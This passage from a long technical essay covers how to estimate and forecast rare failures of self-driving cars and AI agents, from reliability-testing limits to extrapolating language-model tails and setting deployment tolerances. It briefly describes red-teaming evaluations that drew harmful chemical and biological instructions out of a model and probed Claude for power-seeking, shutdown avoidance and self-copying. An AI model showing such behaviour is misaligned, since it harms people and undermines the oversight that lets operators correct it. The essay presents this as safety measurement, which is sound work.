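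Real faults differ in how often they cause failures, so most systems should fall between these extremes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable, because developers tend to find and remove the most frequent faults first. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

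In his arithmetic, Koopman assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. With machine learning, retraining on one failure might also prevent similar failures that nobody has seen, which would make his example too pessimistic. It might also fail to fix the original problem. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, which trains one system to do the whole driving task.

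Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have in effect given up on catching every edge case and now rely on remote human assistants. He thinks catching enough edge cases to manage without this help is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. But his evidence is mostly individual incidents, and he gives no figures for surprises per mile, so the essay can't show whether robotaxis have stopped improving or are improving slowly. He also counts any mistake not due to an equipment defect as an edge case, a definition so broad that edge cases would be hard to exhaust.

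Remote assistants make a robotaxi's record harder to interpret. If a person helps whenever the vehicle is unsure, a good record reflects the vehicle and the assistant together and doesn't show how the vehicle would perform alone. The same is true of an agent that asks its operator for help during a test.

### The limits of reliability testing

Very low failure rates take too long to demonstrate by testing, even when the tests are perfectly independent and representative. Kalra and Paddock estimate in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a self-driving car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

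Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement that flight software fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, or one failure per 10 billion hours, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

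Butler and Finelli also check whether fixing bugs during testing would help. They fit a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as programmers removed bugs, and extend it to the required reliability. Finding just the last bug that must be removed to reach that reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, which they grant for the sake of argument.

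Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a betting problem. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant but unknown. For an observer with no prior opinion about the rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 1 in 1,000. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test, such as the developer's track record, though that helps less than one might expect. If n earlier products all met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion, which gives 90% after eight successes.

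A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the clean hours before the fix are weaker evidence about the repaired program. The same applies to an agent whose developer changes its model, prompt or tools after the test.

These results do not set one limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, and point out that faster computers have made much longer tests possible. This may help with testing agents, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. An agent may also be allowed a much higher failure rate than an aircraft. If one failure in 100,000 tasks is acceptable, 300,000 clean runs are enough, provided they are independent and resemble the agent's real work.

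As tests get longer, what a clean record can prove is limited mainly by how far the testing equipment can be trusted, including the check that decides whether each result is correct. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this check cannot recognize some serious kind of failure. Clean runs can only raise that chance, because a broken check makes a clean record more likely. If a working check would have found a failure half the time, a clean test raises the chance that the check is broken from 1% to about 2%.

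### Searching for failures

A tester can look for failures in the situations most likely to cause them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing is badly suited to catastrophic failures. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving, a manufacturer needs at least 100 million miles of random testing to know whether the car is worth deploying.

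Their alternative trains a model to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting situation. A reliable agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the researchers train it on failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. To search for a failure, they draw thousands of starting situations at random, run the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

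The experiments used a simulated racing car, where a failure was hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid, where it was falling. For the median humanoid agent, random testing needed about 110,000 attempts to find one fall, while the targeted search needed 33. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a fall, more than the agent made in training. For the racing car, random testing needed about 200 times as many attempts as the targeted search.

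In a related experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so their clean records gave the tester no basis for choosing between them. Targeted testing identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not the most reliable, so developers can't assume that further training makes rare failures less frequent.

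A targeted search on its own doesn't give a failure rate, because it concentrates on dangerous situations. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by the situation's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose 1% of situations in normal use look dangerous, and testers draw half of their 1,000 runs from them. A failure in one of these situations counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and a failure elsewhere counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If there are 20 failures, all in situations that looked dangerous, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 2,500.

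With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000. The reduction for the racing car was smaller, from 11,000 attempts to 750.

The drawback of this method is that it depends on the predictor. In the example above, a single failure in a situation that looked safe would raise the estimate from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 420. If the predictor overlooks a whole class of failures, most tests will contain none of them and the estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method is insufficient if the final agent fails in ways quite unlike its weaker predecessors. As a partial safeguard, they suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

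*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a similar compromise that draws some test cases from normal operation and others from situations predicted to be dangerous. The method calculates an upper bound on the failure rate rather than just an estimate. DNV notes that the bound is valid only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed mix of situations matches actual use.

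For a language-model agent, that mix is much harder to specify than the shape of a racetrack. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation. Most such methods for testing self-driving cars therefore worked only in simple scenarios. An agent that reads email and writes code faces far more variables. Targeted search is still a good way to find its faults, but a failure rate calculated from the search is much less reliable. The weights correct only the rate, so the tester still doesn't know how many failures each fault would cause in deployment.

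### What to report beside the failure rate

Here are invented results for two agents that each failed 30 times in 30,000 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar runs | 3,000 | 300 |
| Groups with a failure | 30 | 4 |
| Largest cluster | 1 | 24 |
| Kinds of failure | 3 | 4 |
| Kinds seen in only one cluster | 0 | 4 |
| Longest time to detection | 3 actions | more than 400 actions |

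Both agents have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the estimate for agent B is much less certain. Agent A's 30 failures are separate events, and the upper end of the 95% interval for their expected number is about twice the lower end. Agent B's failures amount to only four events, so the upper end is about nine times the lower end. A reader could not tell these cases apart without knowing how the runs were grouped.

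The kinds of failure seen only once indicate how much the test has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result, puts the chance that the next independent failure is of a new kind at roughly the share of failures so far whose kind has occurred only once. Each cluster should count as one failure. The estimate is close to zero for agent A and close to 100% for agent B, although four clusters are too few for a reliable figure. In Koopman's example, if nothing were fixed, the estimate would be about 99% for the vehicle with 100,000 kinds of surprise and almost zero for the one with 100.

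Time to detection is the most direct evidence about q, the detection probability. Agent B's entry is "more than 400 actions" because the test ended before anybody noticed the fault, which the testers found only later in the logs. Testers should report such cases as censored rather than omit them, since these are the faults most likely to cause large clusters in deployment. The end of the test may also have cut short the largest cluster, which had 24 failures.

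After a clean test, the developer can still report how the runs were grouped, but has no failures from which to measure detection. One remedy is to plant known faults and count how many failures each causes before somebody notices. Even if testers quickly notice all of 20 planted faults, up to about 14% of similar faults could still escape quick detection, at 95% confidence. Planted faults are also probably easier to notice than faults nobody thought of.

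## Forecasting the worst failures in deployment from a small test

An agent that passes all 1,000 inputs in a test may have come much closer to failing on some than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast the risk of the worst input in a much larger set. Their method can work when deployment has 100 to 1,000 times as many inputs as the test, but it fails when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacked. It also forecasts the risk of single inputs, not the size of a cluster.

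### Extending a line from the highest scores

The method needs a continuous risk score for every input. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled response to that input shows the unwanted behaviour. With M test inputs, the procedure has four steps.

1. Convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Rank the scores, and estimate the share S of all inputs that would score above the i-th highest as i/(M + 1).
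3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. For a deployment of n inputs, find the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting Q(n) back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst input. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a line. It shows that the largest values from many different distributions approach one of three forms, and in one of these, the Gumbel form, ln S falls linearly at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that language models have this form, by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training. They test this assumption but don't prove it.

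Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1% have a failure probability p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 1,000. The number of zeros in the odds falls by a quarter, from four to three. If the straight line through these two points (a ≈ −8.0, b ≈ −22.4) continues to hold, the number of zeros falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of inputs, n.

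| Number of inputs | Forecast failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

If the agent responds once to each of a million inputs, the line implies about eight failures. The test, with one response per input, would produce no failures more than 99% of the time.

Such small probabilities are hard to measure. Estimating a p of 1 in 10,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of responses to the same input. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoid this by choosing a specific harmful output and calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities. An agent can usually fail in many ways over a long series of actions, so its tester would have to sample many runs or find another score to use instead.

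### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts that tried to get instructions out of a model. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a lognormal curve fitted to all the scores. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

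The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method's errors also seem to have a long tail. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and they made up about a third of the method's forecasts, compared with 72% of the lognormal curve's.

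A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts to assign Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

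In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt instead of calculating the probability of one output. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

None of the deployments in these experiments was more than 1,000 times the size of the test, so the worked example is at the edge of what Jones and colleagues checked. They also drew the test and deployment inputs from the same source, an assumption that would fail if people adapted their attacks to the model or started using it for new kinds of work.

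### A kind of input that the test lacks

Now suppose that one input in 100,000 is an invoice in two currencies, and that the agent gets these wrong half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) of containing no such invoice, but a deployment of a million inputs contains about ten. The forecast chance of failure on the worst input is still 1 in 18, although the true chance is 1 in 2, and these invoices raise the expected number of failures from about eight to about 13.

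A better curve through the same 1,000 scores would not help, because the scores on ordinary invoices may contain no information about two-currency invoices. In the one test in a hundred that does include a two-currency invoice, the forecast is too high. The single high score pulls the line so far that it predicts a worst input on which the agent fails more than 99.9% of the time.

A tester can check the method by using 100 of the test inputs to forecast the worst of the other 900. This check would show whether the tail changes shape within the range of the test, but it would almost never reveal a kind of input that occurs once in 100,000.

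### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of the forecast for the highest deployment score into parts:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds + remainder.

The noise arises because the top ten scores are a random draw. Apart from its scale, the noise has the same distribution for every model. It also tends to make forecasts too high, because the highest score in a test is on average rarer than its rank suggests, which tilts the line. With ten scores, a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 1,000 times larger than the test, the average forecast is as high as the worst score in a deployment almost 10,000 times larger than the test. In the worked example, the forecast p for the worst input would be about 13%, when it would typically be about 7%. Better plotting positions can remove this bias,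 but much of the random variation would remain.

The error from curvature depends on the model. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than a line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they level off. Missing kinds of input can only lower the forecast relative to the truth. If the worst input of the missing kind is worse than all the others, this error is the gap between it and the worst of the others. The remainder is small for some tails but can be as large as the noise for others, including power laws and scores with a ceiling.

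Schwarzer and Niekum tested such forecasts on 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, using eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at one or more deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest too low, the actual probability ranged from 5 times the forecast (Gemma 3 1B) to 246 times (Gemma 3 27B). This error showed no consistent trend as models got larger.

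The method can also overestimate risk. With 5,000 test prompts and a deployment ten times larger, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores computed on WildChat conversations. For a score similar to the offensive-word score, it was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A user therefore can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin learned from a different score or test size.

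Forecasts are less accurate when the test differs from deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model only on the mildest family of attacks and deployed it against the others, the average squared error of the forecasts rose from 3.1 to 13.8, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

No forecaster can learn about missing inputs from unrelated ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the line's error on the deployment set. The simplest way to make failures predictable might be to make the model fail everywhere. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the worst probability of leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their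 main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a score.

| Setting | Reduction in squared forecast error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to keep a password secret | about 60-fold | less than 6-fold from training only to lower the risk |
| Simulated agent avoiding traps on a grid | 14-fold | 15-fold from training only to raise its return |
| Toxic user prompts, with the model changed as little as possible | 3.2-fold | none reported |

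In the password setting, the typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. On the grid, ordinary training to do the task better improved the forecast as much as the new method did. The new method did better there only after the researchers corrected both sets of forecasts using their errors on the training tasks. It then reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

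The first two settings are artificial, and Schwarzer and Niekum built them so that the test would usually lack a rare, dangerous kind of input. The third is the most relevant to real use. The improvements reported from an earlier attempt on toxic prompts were much larger, but the researchers discount them because the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.

Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't detect. The password score measured only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of two versions of a larger model, the original and the trained one. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

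The developer also needs training data containing the rare kinds of input, which is a harder problem. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new sets of inputs, but only of kinds the model had trained on. A developer who has never thought of two-currency invoices can't use this method to make failures on them predictable, unless the training happens to generalize to such invoices.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

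A tester can make failures happen more often and then correct for the increase, instead of extrapolating from near misses. Uesato and colleagues applied this method, importance sampling, to starting situations, but it also works on a language model's responses. The tester samples from an altered model that fails often and weights each faulty response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a particular faulty response 1% of the time and the real model gives it one time in a million, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

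The correction works only if the altered model produces every important form of failure often enough to appear in the sample. The tester also has to cause many failures on purpose, which Schwarzer and Niekum note may be dangerous when failures are severe. For an agent with access to real payments, the test would need an isolated copy of the payment system.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published in October, compare importance sampling with a form of extrapolation. Their method applies to a model that a developer has fine-tuned to make some failure rarer. Fine-tuning changes the probability of every possible next token, and the method reverses that change and then continues in the same direction. A dial α controls how far it goes, with −1 for the fine-tuned model, 0 for the original and positive values for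 models that fail more often than the original. (This α is unrelated to the tail index.)

The tester first scans different values of α without checking any responses for failures, and measures how far the responses move away from those of the original model. This indicates roughly where failures become common but have not yet levelled off. The tester then checks about 1,000 responses at that setting, α*. The share that fail gives a rate P*, and the token probabilities of those failures give s, the slope of the log failure rate at α*. The estimate at any other setting β is

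P(β) = P* · e^((β − α*)s).

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison took. At α* = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 responses, or 12%. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.12 × e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or about 1 in 55,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of three.

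Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates that the researchers had measured directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. Measuring rates that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of responses. Importance sampling was about as accurate on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form, but it was sometimes badly wrong on longer programs. The table gives five of the 12 results for longer programs; a value of 1 is a perfect estimate.

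| Share of real failures whose form appeared in the altered model's sample | Measured failure rate | Extrapolation ÷ measured rate | Importance sampling ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 8,300 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1 in 140 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 50 times too low. A user who looked only at the interval would have thought the estimate was precise. The sample gives no sign of the forms of failure it missed, so the best warning is a large disagreement with another method. In the second row, one rare failure had most of the weight. A user can detect this by removing the most heavily weighted failure and checking how much the estimate changes.

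Extrapolation assumes that the log failure rate stays close to a straight line from α* to the real model. Reichherzer and colleagues' procedure gives no estimate if more than half of the responses at α* fail, if fewer than two do, or if the slope has the wrong sign. These rules catch obvious problems but can't detect a bend in the line between α* and the real model. The method also needs the token probabilities of both models, and the evidence so far comes from one model writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. It measures how often random variation in the responses causes a failure, so it can't reveal failures on inputs that nobody thought to test.

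### Climbing towards severe behaviour

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that searches across prompts and needs only the model's responses. The method generates 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and makes small changes to those prompts to produce a new set whose responses are all at least as severe as the mildest one kept. It repeats this until enough responses cross the chosen threshold. With each round, the severity cutoff rises and the probability that a random prompt reaches it falls by a factor of ten.

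They used this to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. The cut-offs for successive rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate required 3,700 responses, whereas the same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced only about one response that long.

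In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five runs agreed with the directly measured rate. Eshra and colleagues don't claim that the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they checked. The method also assumes that the search can reach very severe responses through moderately severe ones. That is plausible when severity is measured by length, but an agent that either deletes a database or doesn't may give no intermediate signs to guide the search.

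The larger problem for an operator is that the prompts don't resemble real requests. The method builds them from 40 tokens chosen at random with the help of a second language model, and switching to a different second model changed some estimates by a factor of almost 60. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token response was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons between models on the same prompts, not as estimates of failure rates in deployment. An operator can repeat the estimate with several sources of prompts to see how much the choice matters.

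By contrast, OpenAI's deployment simulation, as Eshra and colleagues describe it, measures how often a model shows unwanted behaviour in conversations like those it would have in deployment, but loses precision when the behaviour is very rare. In a sample of 100,000 independent conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 would appear about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. A behaviour that occurs once in a million would not appear at all in 90% of such samples.

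Forecasting from the simulation requires assuming that future conversations will resemble the simulated ones. A clearly different rate in monitoring after release would show the user that there is a problem. When a behaviour is very rare, a count of zero means the simulation is too small to estimate the rate, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound on it.

### Estimating the tail index directly

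An operator who has a record of cluster sizes can try to estimate the tail index α from the largest ones. The usual tool is the Hill estimator. Choose a cut-off u, take the k clusters larger than u, with sizes x₁ to x_k, and calculate

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

Suppose the cut-off is 100 failures and three clusters exceed it, with 150, 300 and 2,000 failures. The natural logarithms of their sizes divided by the cut-off add up to 4.5, so the estimated tail exponent is 3/4.5, or 0.67, which implies an infinite mean. Without the largest cluster, the estimate would be 1.33 and the mean would be finite. With so few clusters, whether the mean appears finite depends mostly on whether the largest one occurred during the period on record.

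Lowering the cut-off adds data, but much of it may come from a part of the distribution that doesn't follow the power law. The uneven system from earlier sections has a tail index of exactly 1.5. For each cut-off, the table gives the value that the Hill estimator approaches with unlimited data, and the usual 95% interval around it for a record of 1,000 faults.

| Cut-off | Faults above it, out of 1,000 | Hill estimate | Usual 95% interval |
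|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 400 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| 10 failures | 35 | 1.34 | 0.90 to 1.79 |
| 100 failures | about 1 | 1.48 | too few to calculate |

At the lowest cut-off, the operator would be very confident that the mean is infinite, when it is 3. The highest cut-off removes nearly all the bias but leaves very little data.

The line that Jones and colleagues fit has the same problem. When Schwarzer and Niekum raised the number of fitted scores from 10 to 500, the average forecast of the longest reply in WildChat went from too high to too low. For another score, based on how improbable each reply was under a language model, the average error grew about sixfold. A common safeguard is to plot the estimate at many cut-offs and trust it only if it stays level over a wide range of them.

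Even that check can fail when the record mixes two kinds of fault. Suppose 99% of faults come from the steady system, where people notice every failure with probability 1/3, and 1% come from the uneven system. The true tail index is 1.5, because the uneven faults dominate the largest clusters. In a record of 1,000 faults, about 17 steady faults cause more than ten failures, and in seven such records out of ten, no uneven fault does. The Hill estimate from those 17 is typically about 4, with an interval from about 2.1 to 6.0, so the operator would wrongly rule out an infinite variance.

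The steady system alone has no tail index, but the formula still produces a number. If the operator can tell the kinds of fault apart, estimating each tail separately is safer, although the rare kind will usually have too few clusters for a useful estimate.

### The worst input and the largest cluster

In the worked example, the worst of a million inputs has a 1 in 18 chance of making the agent fail. That input causes at most one failure if it arrives once, but about 78 failures a day if a scheduled job sends it to the agent every minute, until somebody notices. The forecast is the same in both cases because the method does not include how often an input recurs or the detection probability q.

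Forecasting the total number of failures doesn't solve this. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure among n inputs, but they treat the inputs as independent draws with one response each. Under that assumption, the eight failures expected in a million responses would have a standard deviation of only about 3. A common cause or a reused early mistake could make the real standard deviation far larger. Failure rates from importance sampling, Reichherzer and colleagues' method and deployment simulation have the same limitation.

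Forecasting cluster size requires a score that measures it. Eshra and colleagues come closest to this because they also look for responses that repeat themselves endlessly, and each one resembles a small cluster that nobody stops. However, they cap responses at about 20,000 tokens, so they can't see how long the repetition would have lasted.

In principle, a tester could let each fault in a simulation continue until a realistic monitor or reviewer noticed it, and use the logarithm of the number of failures as the score. For a power law, plotting ln S against that score gives a straight line with a slope of −α, so the method of Jones and colleagues would apply directly. In the uneven system, about one fault in 100 causes more than 25 failures, and one in 1,000 causes more than 120. Extending the line from the one-in-1,000 point to 100,000 faults gives a largest cluster of about 12,000 failures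 if α is 1, 2,600 if α is 1.5, and 1,200 if α is 2. Ten large clusters are too few to tell these values of α apart.

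## Deciding whether a system may run unsupervised

An operator usually has to decide about deployment before anybody knows the tail index. They can still do so by starting from the largest loss that they and the people affected could absorb, then working back in four steps to what the agent may do.

1. State the absorbable loss, both for one cluster and for a whole year.
2. Estimate the chance of exceeding it in a year at the planned scale.
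3. Compare that chance with a tolerance chosen beforehand.
4. Repeat the estimate with every tail index that fits the evidence, and check whether the answer changes.

Choosing the tolerance beforehand matters because an operator who has already paid for an agent can nearly always find a tolerance that it meets.

### The repeated-fault model at full scale

If k independent faults occur in a year, the chance that at least one of them causes more than B failures is about

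1 − e^(−k · P(N > B)).

In the uneven system, P(N > B) is about 1.33B^(−1.5). Suppose there are 100,000 faults a year and the operator can absorb 10,000 failures from one fault. The expected number of clusters larger than this is 0.133 a year, so at least one occurs in about 12% of years. To reduce that to 1% of years, the operator would have to be able to absorb about 56,000 failures from one fault or cut faults to about 7,600 a year.

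At ten times the scale, clusters above any given size are ten times as frequent. The expected number above 10,000 failures rises to 1.33 a year, and 74% of years have at least one. To meet the 1% tolerance, the company now has to be able to absorb a cluster of about 260,000 failures, 4.6 times as many as before. A company whose capacity to absorb failures grows in proportion to its business therefore becomes safer as it expands. If that capacity also grows tenfold, the yearly chance of exceeding it falls from 12% to 4%.

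Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step. The table changes only the density of q, to αq^(α−1), which gives a tail index of α.

| Tail index α | Mean failures per fault | Chance of a cluster above 10,000 in a year | Absorbable loss needed for a 1% tolerance | Faults a year allowed if 10,000 is absorbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 83% | 740,000 | 580 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 12% | 56,000 | 7,600 |
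| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 in 30,000 | 1,000 | 30 million |

The mean changes too, but that explains little of the difference. At α = 1.5, twice as many faults would double the number of failures but raise the loss that must be absorbable only from 56,000 to about 89,000.

An operator who considers the three values of α equally likely should average the three probabilities, which puts the chance of a cluster above 10,000 at about 32%, two and a half times the figure for α = 1.5. Nearly all of that 32% comes from the heaviest tail. Since a small test can't distinguish the three values, the operator could limit what the agent can do, keep it under supervision, or start with at most 580 faults a year, which meets the tolerance in all three cases.

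### What each criterion hides

Operators could use several other criteria in the second and third steps. Here they are for the uneven system and the steady one, each with 100,000 faults a year. In the steady system, people notice each failure with probability 1/3.

| Criterion | Uneven system | Steady system | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 300,000 | 300,000 | Whether failures come singly or in clusters |
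| Variance of failures per fault | infinite | 6 | How heavy the tail is, once the variance is infinite |
| 99% value at risk of the year's largest cluster | 56,000 | 40 | Everything that happens in the worst 1% of years |
| 99% conditional value at risk of the same | about 170,000 | 43 | How much the figure depends on an assumed tail |
| Chance of a cluster above 10,000 | 12% | practically none | How far above 10,000 it goes |

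The 99% value at risk is the level that the loss does not exceed in 99% of years. Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Perrier recommends both for comparing a workflow with and without AI, but notes the common criticism that value at risk does not reflect the shape of the distribution beyond the chosen level. Suppose the steady system also had a 1-in-200 chance each year of a cluster of a million failures. Its value at risk would rise only from 40 to 42, while its conditional value at risk would rise to about 500,000.

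For a Pareto tail, conditional value at risk is α/(α − 1) times value at risk. The multiple is 1.7 at α = 2.5, 3 at α = 1.5 and 6 at α = 1.2, and it is infinite if α is at most 1. An operator who can't tell whether α is 0.9 or 1.2 therefore has no usable figure for conditional value at risk. The probability of a loss larger than the operator can absorb is finite for either α, which is a good reason to base the decision on that probability.

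The probability of ruin is the chance that, over a given period, a loss exceeds what the operator can survive. It depends heavily on the length of that period, so a tolerance means very little unless the period is stated. A 12% annual chance becomes about 72% over ten years, and even a 1% annual chance becomes about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. The probability of ruin also does not account for anything short of ruin, including the benefits of running the agent.

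### Expected value and the refusal of ruin

People who agree on all of these figures may still disagree about deployment. Some would choose the option with the highest expected value, counting the benefits lost to supervision. Suppose a company is worth $5 million, including its future profits, and would save $1 million a year by running the uneven system unsupervised. A cluster of more than 10,000 failures would bankrupt it. The expected cost of bankruptcy is about $620,000 a year, so deployment has the higher expected value, even though the company would last only about eight years on average. Someone who owns a hundred such companies, with independent failures, might reasonably accept this, but the employees and customers of one company can't spread their risk that way.

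The sacrificed benefits can be large. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors. They also give an estimate that poor insurance could cost the US about $200 billion in GDP over a decade by slowing adoption. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the lead author's employer, made this estimate by scaling an International Monetary Fund forecast by a change in the country's score for AI readiness. The estimate is rough, the company has a stake in AI insurance, and the figure measures the cost of poor insurance, not of supervision.

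The opposite position is to refuse any exposure to ruin, however small the probability. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss is irreversible and total. It treats such a loss as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it at any probability above zero. It also argues that small risks accumulate. Someone who repeatedly takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin has a 63% chance of being ruined within 10,000 attempts, and that chance approaches 100% as the attempts continue.

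That last step assumes the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If a 1% annual risk halves every year, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2%. A developer could use this argument to defend a dangerous early period, but would need evidence that the risk is falling.

Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for harm that spreads widely and can't be reversed. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, and they regard even the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited. By this standard, normal risk management is enough for a refund agent that could bankrupt its owner, but the principle might apply to an agent that could spread through networks on which many other systems depend. They think analysts can tell the two kinds of harm apart by examining how the harm would spread, without estimating its probability. This is useful for a new system with no record.

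### The dismal theorem

Climate economists dispute how an uncertain tail affects expected value. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that learning from data does not remove the problem. If losses follow a normal distribution with an unknown spread, the true spread may be larger than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a Student's t-distribution, whose tail is a power law. Averaging over the three tail indices above had a similar effect, because the heaviest tail dominated the result.

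His result, known as the dismal theorem, combines this tail with strong aversion to extreme losses, and the expected loss becomes infinite. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version. Let c be consumption, the goods and services that people have to live on. A standard utility function is

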